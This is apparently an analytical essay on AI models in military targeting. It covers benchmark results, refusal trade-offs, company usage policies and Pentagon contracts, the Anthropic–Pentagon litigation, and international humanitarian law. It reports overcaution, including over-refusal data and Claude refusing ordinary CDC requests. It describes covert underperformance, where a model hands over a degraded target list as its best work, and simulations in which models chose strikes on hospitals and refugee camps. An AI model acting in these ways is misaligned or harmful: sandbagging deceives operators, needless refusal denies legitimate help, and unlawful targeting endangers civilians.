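Few officers will tell a model that they want to commit a war crime. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic test, asking nine models for plans in 136 anonymised scenarios from conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the decisions where a legal constraint applied, and GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop in the field complied in only 31% to 38.5%, and their compliance fell much further when they were compressed to run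 faster. Most violations happened because the model failed to notice that a rule applied.

Refusal rates in *WARBENCH* ranged from 0.7% to 18.4%. The commercial models refused the scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. Across the nine models, refusal rates and legal compliance have a correlation of about 0.7, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two are completely decoupled. The correlation comes mainly from the small models, which rarely refuse and often break the law. Among the three commercial models, the one that refused least complied with the law best, which supports the narrower point that refusing more does not make a model more lawful.

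All of these tests used public versions of models that are now at least one generation old. None of them tested whether a model can recognize which stage it is serving. To test that, researchers would have to place the same request, such as ranking the twelve sites, in several workflows and count how often the model declined in the ones where it should.

### Wrong refusals and wrong help

A model that cannot be sure which stage a request serves will sometimes refuse an aid agency and sometimes help a targeteer its maker wanted it to refuse. Let *p* be the probability that a request belongs to a forbidden stage, *H* the average harm of helping when it does, and *R* the average harm of refusing when it does not. Refusing does less expected harm when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*R*. If *H* is 99 times *R*, the model should refuse whenever *p* is above 1%.

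On those numbers, a maker would refuse nearly everything near a battlefield, but *H* and *R* are both easy to misjudge. *H* should count only the harm that the refusal would prevent. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, although retraining the users takes much longer. If the replacement gives the answer that the first model withheld, the refusal has prevented very little harm. *R* can also be large. Johns and colleagues note that a refusal leaves the operator to proceed without help, and if the request was to check a strike plan for legal conflicts, the strike may go ahead unchecked.

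Wrong help can still do great harm, and it is harder to notice than a refusal. Drinkall had three models act as nations in 90 simulated crises, choosing from 30 actions that included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. Llama 3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Half the available actions were attacks, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression, and these are old models. But the models chose the unlawful targets themselves, and training a model to refuse unlawful requests does not stop it from proposing an unlawful strike in response to a lawful request.

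A maker could train the model to weigh *H* against *R* case by case. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* cautions that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be adjudicating morality "at a very broad level". A fixed rule about stages relies less on such judgement but leads to more mistakes when the stage is unclear.

### Refusing openly, and helping on conditions

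An open refusal at least lets the user know to look elsewhere. A model might instead give a deliberately worse answer and present it as its best, such as by leaving a warehouse off a ranked list of targets. In targeting, this is more dangerous than either openly refusing or helping, because the analyst would treat the list as complete and the attack might hit the next building on it. Hidden refusals would also make the model impossible to test, because nobody could distinguish them from ordinary errors.

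Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, rules this out. According to the passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but must be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". In practice, models sometimes neither refuse nor answer, usually by staying general or changing the subject. FitzGerald and colleagues counted such replies as deflections and found rates of up to 21.3%. Deflections need not be deceptive, but a busy reader could mistake a vague answer for a complete one. Blank replies are also ambiguous, since they could look like a network fault.

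Explaining a refusal helps because a soldier who learns that a request would breach a particular rule can reconsider the plan. A soldier who reads only "I can't help with that" will probably rephrase the question. Among the models that Mavi and colleagues tested, the rate of explained refusals ranged from 8% of prompts for o3-mini to 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A model can also take a middle course between refusing and simply helping by setting conditions on its help. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) suggests that Claude's constitution should require any use in armed conflict to comply with IHL, and should have the model flag precautions, such as real-time verification of a target, before it recommends an attack. The comment cites a strike on a school that followed from out-of-date maps. Under these conditions, a model would still produce a ranking or a target summary,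 but it would date each source and point out, for example, that nobody had confirmed a building's use since March.

Conditions such as dating sources and adding warnings suit a model that cannot tell which stage it is serving. Dates on sources are as useful to an aid agency as to someone selecting targets, and a mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken refusal. Other conditions depend on facts the model cannot check. If its maker allows help with target nomination only when a person will examine the evidence before the strike, the model has to take the customer's word that this will happen. A warning also protects the people in a targeted building only if someone with the authority to stop the attack reads it in time.

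## What limits have AI companies set?

AI companies set limits on military use in public usage policies and in government contracts. The public policy applies to ordinary customers, who accept it along with the terms of service or a licence, as Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains. A government contract can replace those rules with looser ones, so a company can forbid targeting software in its public policy and still supply a model for a targeting system under a contract. Outsiders usually know these contracts only from extracts that the company publishes or a journalist obtains.

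### From bans to exceptions

In 2018, the year its employees protested against Project Maven, Google pledged in its new AI principles not to pursue weapons or surveillance technology. It still won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract in December 2022, and it deleted the pledge in February 2025. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes Google's reason for the deletion, "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

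A year earlier, in January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes* describes the removal as quiet and says it was meant to allow talks about cybersecurity tools for critical infrastructure. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) supports the word "quiet", since its entry for 10 January 2024 mentions clearer wording and more guidance for particular services but not the end of the military ban.

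OpenAI then gave examples of uses that had little to do with targeting, including cyber defence with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and reducing paperwork for staff at the US Agency for International Development. By the end of February 2026, the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes".

OpenAI's public *Usage policies* (2025) and the 2026 version both prohibit weapons "development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons. However, OpenAI has changed who can get an exception.

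### The public rules

Anthropic has made its public rules on weapons more specific. An earlier version, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, covered designing and producing weapons and developing ways to deliver them, but its weapons clause did not mention targeting. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* prohibits developing or operating software for the "targeting, fire control, or engagement" functions of weapons. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gives 12 November as the date the current version took effect and describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

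A separate clause prohibits tracking people without their consent, whether live or by analysing data already collected, and gives battlefield management as an example. Together, the two clauses cover the stages from collection and fusion to engagement. Aggregated analysis is allowed unless someone uses it for a prohibited purpose. Claude could therefore rank twelve sites by activity for an aid agency but not for a private targeting firm.

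OpenAI's public policy is broader. Besides the ban on weapons, it requires OpenAI's approval for any national security or intelligence purpose. This requirement covers every stage of the kill chain, even translating an intercepted call.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no clause on weapons or military use. Its most relevant rules prohibit facilitating violence and tracking people without their consent, and Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms.

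xAI, which now publishes its terms under the name SpaceXSI, forbids users to develop weapons of mass destruction but does not mention targeting. SpaceXSI (2026) also forbids them to "destroy property" or critically harm human life. Taken literally, those two rules would prohibit almost any air strike, even one on an empty missile store. The company can hardly mean them to bind the Pentagon, to which it has promised all lawful use.

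Anthropic and OpenAI both say publicly that they can make exceptions to their restrictions. OpenAI can conditionally approve a specific partner for a specific use. Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Readers can therefore learn very little from a company's public ban on targeting software about what it will allow an air force to do.

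### The government terms

American military contracts usually start from "any lawful use", which lets the military use a model for whatever the law permits. Any further limit is an exception. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, has announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Anthropic is not among them.

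Anthropic asked for two exceptions. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company would not support mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that leave people out of the loop altogether and "automate selecting and engaging targets". The statement lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations as work Claude was already doing. Amodei added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

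On the stage map, the limit on weapons applies only at engagement. The limit on surveillance applies at collection and fusion, but it covers only domestic surveillance, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence. It does not protect a man telephoning from a warehouse abroad, although the public policy would bar a private user of Claude from tracking him. Two people told The Washington Post that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets in Iran. If they are right, that use broke neither limit, provided that people then decided on the strikes.

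OpenAI summarised its limit on weapons as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The limit in the contract extract it published is narrower. The Pentagon may not use the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or to "assume other high-stakes decisions" that require a person's approval under the same rules.

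This second limit covers the approval stage, which neither Anthropic's two exceptions nor Google's reported clause mentions. In the example of the missile store near a clinic, a model could not validate the warehouse as a target or approve the list if the law or Pentagon policy reserves those decisions for people. It could still write the target folder, estimate the damage to the clinic and recommend a decision.

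Three days after reaching the agreement, the parties added terms on surveillance. One term excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless they sign a new agreement. That limit depends on who the customer is, so it applies at every stage of the kill chain. Under this contract, an analyst on a combatant commander's staff may use the model to translate an intercept, but an analyst at the National Security Agency may not.

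In July OpenAI published its Principles for National Security Partnerships, which it says also apply to its existing Pentagon work (OpenAI, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, 2026). Of these documents, only the Principles deal with targeting at length. Targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed", but OpenAI promises heightened scrutiny of systems that automate substantial parts of the targeting process or perform critical functions in it. Reviewers should consider the system's role, how close it comes to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively. A model that ranks targets for a commander would probably receive this scrutiny and might well pass it.

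The Information reported the terms of Google's deal with the Pentagon, and other outlets have quoted its report. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026), the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "(including target selection)" without appropriate human oversight and control. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

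The words in brackets may not limit nomination, because they come straight after "autonomous weapons" and so may cover only target selection by such a weapon. In that case, the clause would not cover a ranked list of targets that goes to an officer. Even if the words cover all target selection, the clause allows it with appropriate human oversight.

Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI accepted the general standard of "all lawful use" and did not respond to requests for comment. The reports give no more specific standard for xAI.

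Microsoft has sold OpenAI's models to the military through its Azure cloud, where Microsoft's own terms also apply. Its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* requires "meaningful human oversight", as appropriate for the application and circumstances, but does not define it. In September 2026 Microsoft also published a code of conduct for its own models, which is still a draft and sets no contract terms. The draft puts human control ahead of finishing a task.

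Companies also set limits by choosing which work to bid for. The Pentagon held a $100 million contest for software that would let commanders steer swarms of drones by voice. Google advanced in the contest but withdrew in February 2026. It cited a lack of resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI joined a bid but limited its role to turning spoken commands into digital instructions, ruling out drone control, weapon integration and target selection. There is little difference between translating an order for a drone and controlling the drone, particularly if the order is to attack.

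The table sets the public rules beside the government terms. None of them singles out combat assessment.

| Document | Wording | Stage reached | Enforcement | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public policy | No software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement"; no tracking of people without consent | Collection and fusion, nomination, engagement | Monitoring, filters, suspension | Anthropic |
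| Anthropic, Pentagon terms (until 2026) | No weapons that automate "selecting and engaging targets" with no person in the loop | Engagement | Contract, with no view of classified use | Both parties |
| OpenAI, public policy | No weapons use; no national security use without approval | All | Monitoring, loss of access | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Pentagon contract | Not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" or take over decisions, where the rules require a person | Approval, engagement | Cloud-only deployment, OpenAI's filters, cleared staff, termination | Both parties, and perhaps the government alone by changing its policy |
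| OpenAI, national security principles | Targeting allowed under "heightened scrutiny" | Nomination, approval, engagement | OpenAI's own review | OpenAI |
| Google, public policy | No facilitating violence; weapons not named | None by name | Not specified | Google |
| Google, Pentagon contract | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight | Engagement, perhaps nomination | No veto; Google adjusts filters on request | Both parties; the government can ask for looser filters |
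| xAI, Pentagon agreement | "All lawful use" | None known | The law | Lawmakers |
| SpaceXSI (xAI), public policy | No weapons of mass destruction; no critical harm to human life | None by name | Suspension, termination | SpaceXSI |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI terms | "Meaningful human oversight" | None by name | The customer's good faith | Microsoft |

### "Fully", "independently", "appropriate"

Much of the force of these limits depends on a few adverbs and adjectives.

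Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon has two parts, and a weapon must meet both. Suppose Claude picks the warehouse out of twelve sites, matches an aircraft to it and drafts the order, and an officer then presses a button. Software has done nearly all of the selecting, but the limit does not apply because a person was in the loop, even if the officer spent only four seconds on the decision. The gap is deliberate, since Amodei also calls partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy.

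The limit is also provisional. Amodei's main argument is that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and he accepts that these weapons may one day prove critical for defence. He promises not to "knowingly" provide a product that puts soldiers and civilians at risk, but a company may know little about how its model is used on a classified network. Anthropic told a court that it could not see how the military used Claude on such a network.

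OpenAI's published extract does not define "independently". An officer might tell a model to direct drones against any missile launcher in a valley until dawn. Lawyers could disagree about whether the model is acting independently, because it chooses each launcher but the officer chose the valley, the hours and the type of target.

OpenAI's July principles support the second lawyer. OpenAI explains that appropriate human judgement does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. By this definition, the officer may have exercised appropriate judgement without seeing any of the launchers.

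OpenAI describes its February limits as consistent with these principles. That is true if "direct" means "direct without limits set by people". But someone who read in February that OpenAI's technology would not direct autonomous weapons would probably not have expected the valley to be allowed.

The principles also require human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and they warn that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to check it. A commander who approved the valley without knowing that families were sheltering there might fail that test. So the definition does impose a limit, but it governs how well people decide on the conditions more than how many strikes they review.

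OpenAI's principles may be stricter about an arrest than about an attack. They rule out letting an automated system determine that a person meets the legal standard for arrest or detention, but they could permit a weapon that identifies and attacks people within limits set by a commander. OpenAI counts the use of force as a high-stakes decision, so its reviewers could apply the stricter rule to attacks too, though the text doesn't require them to.

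Google's contract, as reported, leaves "appropriate" undefined. Its phrase "should not be used for" is also weak. The Next Web reads it as advice rather than a prohibition, and Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the clause "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. A court might give some weight to a sentence that both parties agreed to, but Google could do little to enforce it, because the company has no veto and its engineers must help loosen the filters if the government asks.

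These companies can write precise rules about human review when they want to. Under Anthropic's public policy, a bank cannot use Claude's recommendation to refuse a loan until a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation has meaningfully reviewed it. The policy also explains what makes someone qualified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published nothing about their Pentagon contracts that describes the review of a proposed target in that much detail.

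### When the customer writes the standard

OpenAI's contract restricts autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so if it dropped a requirement for human control that no law imposed, the contract might no longer prohibit what the policy used to prevent. The same would apply to target approval. If Pentagon policy now requires an officer to validate the warehouse as a target, but next year allows software to validate targets when a strike poses little risk to civilians, a model could take over that decision without any change to the contract.

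OpenAI responds that its contract with the Pentagon explicitly refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so use of its models must meet those standards even if the government later relaxes them. If that is correct, the clause is stronger than OpenAI's critics suppose.

The published extract only partly supports this answer. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing weapons before use. But the sentence that contains the limit refers to law, regulation and Department policy without a date, so a policy rewritten next year would still count as Department policy. The surveillance statutes are cited with years, such as 1978 for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but those are the years Congress passed them.

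Other parts of the contract may settle the matter, but The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets, leaving the public to take the company's claims on trust. Even a standard fixed at signing protects people only to the extent that the 2023 rules required human control.

OpenAI also relies on its power to terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, though it does not expect to need to. It also runs its own filters, and presents this as an advantage over rivals that relaxed their safeguards and depended on usage policies. Nine days before OpenAI made that comparison, Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. OpenAI said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards". Both accounts may be accurate, since neither lists which safeguards are ordinary and which are key.

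A company can rewrite its own standards too, as Google did in 2025. OpenAI expects its July principles to develop like common law, with each decision on a proposed use serving as a precedent for later ones. It has promised to share those precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations, and to announce any resulting changes to the principles. It has not promised to publish the decisions, so the public may never learn which targeting systems passed review.

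## May a company refuse what the law allows?

American military contracts now allow any lawful use by default, so a company that wants its model to refuse a lawful task needs the Pentagon to agree to an exception. Anthropic asked for two exceptions and lost the Pentagon's business. Its case raises the question of whether a company is entitled to set such limits at all, which comes before the question of where in the kill chain they belong.

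### The dispute with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

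That autumn, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to comply. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry to meet defence needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

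Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic received his formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, sent Amodei new contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here."

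Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

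The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition. The challenge went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation during an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

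The majority decided that a supply chain risk requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it, so the decision depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she did not think the law was aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

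The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

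Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the exclusion under the 2018 law and Lin's judgment against the other designation both stand.

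Neither court held that a company must sell its model for every lawful use. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon may respond to a refusal by barring the model from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. The ruling could also reach trained refusals. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and training a model to decline target nominations is one way of shaping its behaviour. A company that wants a limit at any stage of the kill chain therefore now risks having its model barred.

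### The argument for any lawful use

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should accept every lawful use or stay out of military work. It gives three reasons: elected governments, not companies, are accountable for the use of force; armed forces must be able to rely on their tools; and a supplier that can veto uses in combat is dangerous.

The premise about elected governments is the most popular. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the armed forces' future, "not unelected tech executives". Michael has argued that the government should have the final say over how the military uses the technology, according to a person who described the talks to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Unlike Amodei, a president who orders a bad war can be voted out of office.

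This is a good reason for Anthropic not to choose targets, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to help with all of them. A government can be fully answerable for its decisions without being entitled to every private firm's labour. Besides, the demand to allow any lawful use came from a memorandum by Hegseth, and Congress, which is also elected, did not vote on it.

The premise is stronger if a few companies control a technology that armies cannot do without. If all of them refused to help nominate targets, they would in effect set a rule for the country. That was not the case in 2026, when Hegseth had other vendors to turn to and the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven within months. A limit that one company sets in a competitive market is therefore easier to defend than the same limit adopted by every leading company, although the shared limit would prevent more harm.

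Reliability is a more practical worry. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas said of Claude at the hearing in May, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work". A similar problem arose on a small scale in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a targeting cell might not have time to wait for a fix.

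The worry about reliability counts much more against trained refusals than against the written limits that the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over. Officers can plan around a limit they know about, as they do with an aircraft's range, and the Pentagon had known about Anthropic's two limits from the start. They can't plan around a refusal that nobody predicted. Such refusals come from a model's training, not from contract terms, because a model trained to refuse may react to a word such as "engage" in a harmless question.

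The government also feared that Anthropic would deliberately alter Claude. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could alter a model already in place. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. The D.C. Circuit answered that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber", so it will keep needing new versions. That is true, and testing may miss a rare refusal, but both problems apply to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

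The premise about a veto rests largely on one meeting. In the memorandum of 2 March that justified the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". On 24 March he told Lin's court that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

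If Michael's account of the meeting is right, the supplier's apparent veto was an offer to be flexible. When a supplier can waive a limit case by case, someone has to call during an operation, and the supplier has to decide whether that operation deserves help. Nobody needs to call about a limit that has no exceptions. A company that wants to stay out of operations should therefore settle its exceptions in advance or have none.

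Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the Pentagon, grants in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". On this view, a company does wrong by selling a model for some lawful uses and not for others. This distinction is odd, since a partial sale leaves the military with more than no sale would. A partial sale would be worse only if the military came to depend on the model and then discovered the limits on its use.

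### The argument for company limits

Those who defend company limits start from a supplier's ordinary freedom to choose what it sells. A firm that makes lorries need not make bombs, and the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Claude did not suit its needs. The Defense Production Act can limit this freedom in an emergency, but Hegseth did not use the Act after threatening to do so.

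They also argue that the law has fallen behind the technology. Amodei told Michael that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". A rule written on the assumption that a person must read each file offers much less protection once a model can read them all. This argument is stronger for surveillance than for autonomous weapons, on which the Pentagon already has a detailed directive. It also justifies a company's limit only until lawmakers deal with the matter. If Congress debated autonomous weapons and expressly allowed them, Anthropic could still refuse to supply them, but it would need another reason.

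One reason a company might refuse a lawful use is that it knows its product's limits. Amodei wrote in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. A manufacturer that knows a part cracks under load should say so and may refuse to sell it for that use. But the Pentagon runs its own tests on mission-like tasks without Anthropic's supervision, and it can see results in the field that Anthropic cannot, so neither side has all the evidence. The argument will also stop applying as models improve. It can justify refusing for now, but a company that objects in principle to letting software choose whom to kill has to make a moral case.

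### Usage areas and single strikes

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) answered the charge that Anthropic was seeking a veto by writing that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, takes a similar view of operations. According to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt, he told employees that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but added, "You don't get to weigh in on that."

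The distinction is sound for some limits but not others, depending on whether the limit refers to a kind of task or to the facts of a particular target.

| Stage | Can be fixed in advance | Requires a judgement on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Collection and fusion | No mass analysis of Americans' data | No translating a call that may lead to an unlawful strike |
| Nomination | No ranking of targets for attack | No nominating a building whose function is doubtful |
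| Approval | The model never validates a target or consents to an attack | No help with a strike that would do too much harm to civilians |
| Engagement | No connection to a system that releases weapons | No sending the order while patients are outside the clinic |
| Combat assessment | No recommending a second strike | No counting the dead as fighters on weak evidence |

A company can set every limit in the middle column without knowing about the warehouse near the clinic. Applying the limits in the right column requires someone to study the warehouse, and if that person works for the company, the Pentagon's complaint about a veto is fair.

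Fixed limits are therefore possible at every stage, but they are easier to apply at some stages than at others. At collection and fusion, the later use of the work may be undecided, so a workable limit has to be based on whose data it is or who the customer is.

Checking whether the military has kept to a limit can also draw a company into operations. After the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in January, press reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model has to ask about particular operations to find out whether anyone has broken a general limit. It would be better to agree beforehand on who may ask,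 and to ask after the operation.

A trained refusal complicates the distinction further. Anthropic might decide years ahead that Claude should never rank targets, but Claude would apply that rule to a specific list, based on a guess about what the list was for. The officer would lose the tool in the middle of an operation even though no executive had judged the strike.

### The soldier and the doctor

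Soldiers also refuse orders, and the law sometimes requires them to. Under American military law, obeying orders is no defence if the soldier knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. An order to bomb the clinic because it treats enemy wounded would meet that test. An order to bomb the warehouse probably would not, even if the soldier doubted the intelligence, because soldiers must normally presume that an order is lawful.

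The comparison therefore supports training a model to refuse clear war crimes at any stage, but not to refuse lawful work. American law doesn't even let a soldier object to one war while accepting others, since conscientious objectors must oppose war in any form.

The comparison between a model and a soldier is also weak. A court-martial can punish a soldier for wrongly refusing or wrongly obeying an order, but it can't punish a model. A soldier may know the village an order affects, whereas a model has only the text it receives. And other soldiers can carry on when one refuses, but every copy of a model is likely to refuse the same request.

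Doctors are closer to Anthropic's position, because their profession refuses some things that the law allows. The American Medical Association's code of ethics forbids doctors to take part in lawful executions. A doctor may not give the injection, choose the injection site, monitor the prisoner's vital signs or give technical advice, but may certify the death once somebody else has declared it. The association has divided a lethal process into tasks and decided in advance which ones its members should refuse, without ruling on whether any particular prisoner deserves to die.

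Doctors who refuse a treatment on grounds of conscience normally have to say so openly and not stop the patient from going elsewhere. Amodei met both conditions by writing openly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms and by not stopping the Pentagon from using another supplier.

The comparison with doctors is weaker on other points. Doctors refuse to do something themselves, while a company's limit binds thousands of users who may not share its view. Medical associations also have a recognised role in setting their members' ethics, and AI developers have no equivalent body. A company may have commercial reasons for adopting a limit or for dropping it. These differences don't remove the company's right to refuse, but they mean its refusal should be judged on the reasons for it and deserves no special deference just because the company calls it conscience.

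### What Congress has done

Some critics of the Pentagon want Congress, rather than companies, to set the rules. A coalition of groups wrote in a letter to the committees that oversee the armed forces and intelligence that Americans should not have to rely on a private company as "the last line of defense" for their rights, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). The groups said that protecting those rights was Congress's job and asked the committees to summon Hegseth. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) also argues that lawmakers should intervene. MeriTalk reports that the Congressional Research Service has since set out several options for Congress.

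Before the dispute, Congress had mostly asked to be kept informed. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report yearly, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. A bill introduced in 2023 would have denied federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not become law on its own. The 2025 act instead included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise human control over carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

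The two reporting rules let the Pentagon decide the directive's content. It could drop a requirement for human judgement and would only have to notify Congress.

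## What does the law require people to decide, and when?

Congress has left the Pentagon to write its own policy on autonomous weapons, but American forces must also obey international humanitarian law (IHL), which the Pentagon cannot change alone. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. These rules impose duties on people who plan attacks as well as on those who fire.

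### The rules on attack

Under the basic rule of distinction in Article 48, each side must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct its operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it meets two tests. It must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A missile launcher meets the first test by its nature, but the warehouse near the clinic meets it only by its use, so the warehouse may become a civilian object again as soon as the enemy moves the missiles out.

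The proportionality rule, also in Article 51, limits attacks on lawful targets. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The article gives no ratio, and civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker could foresee, not on how many people died. In the Galić judgment of 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

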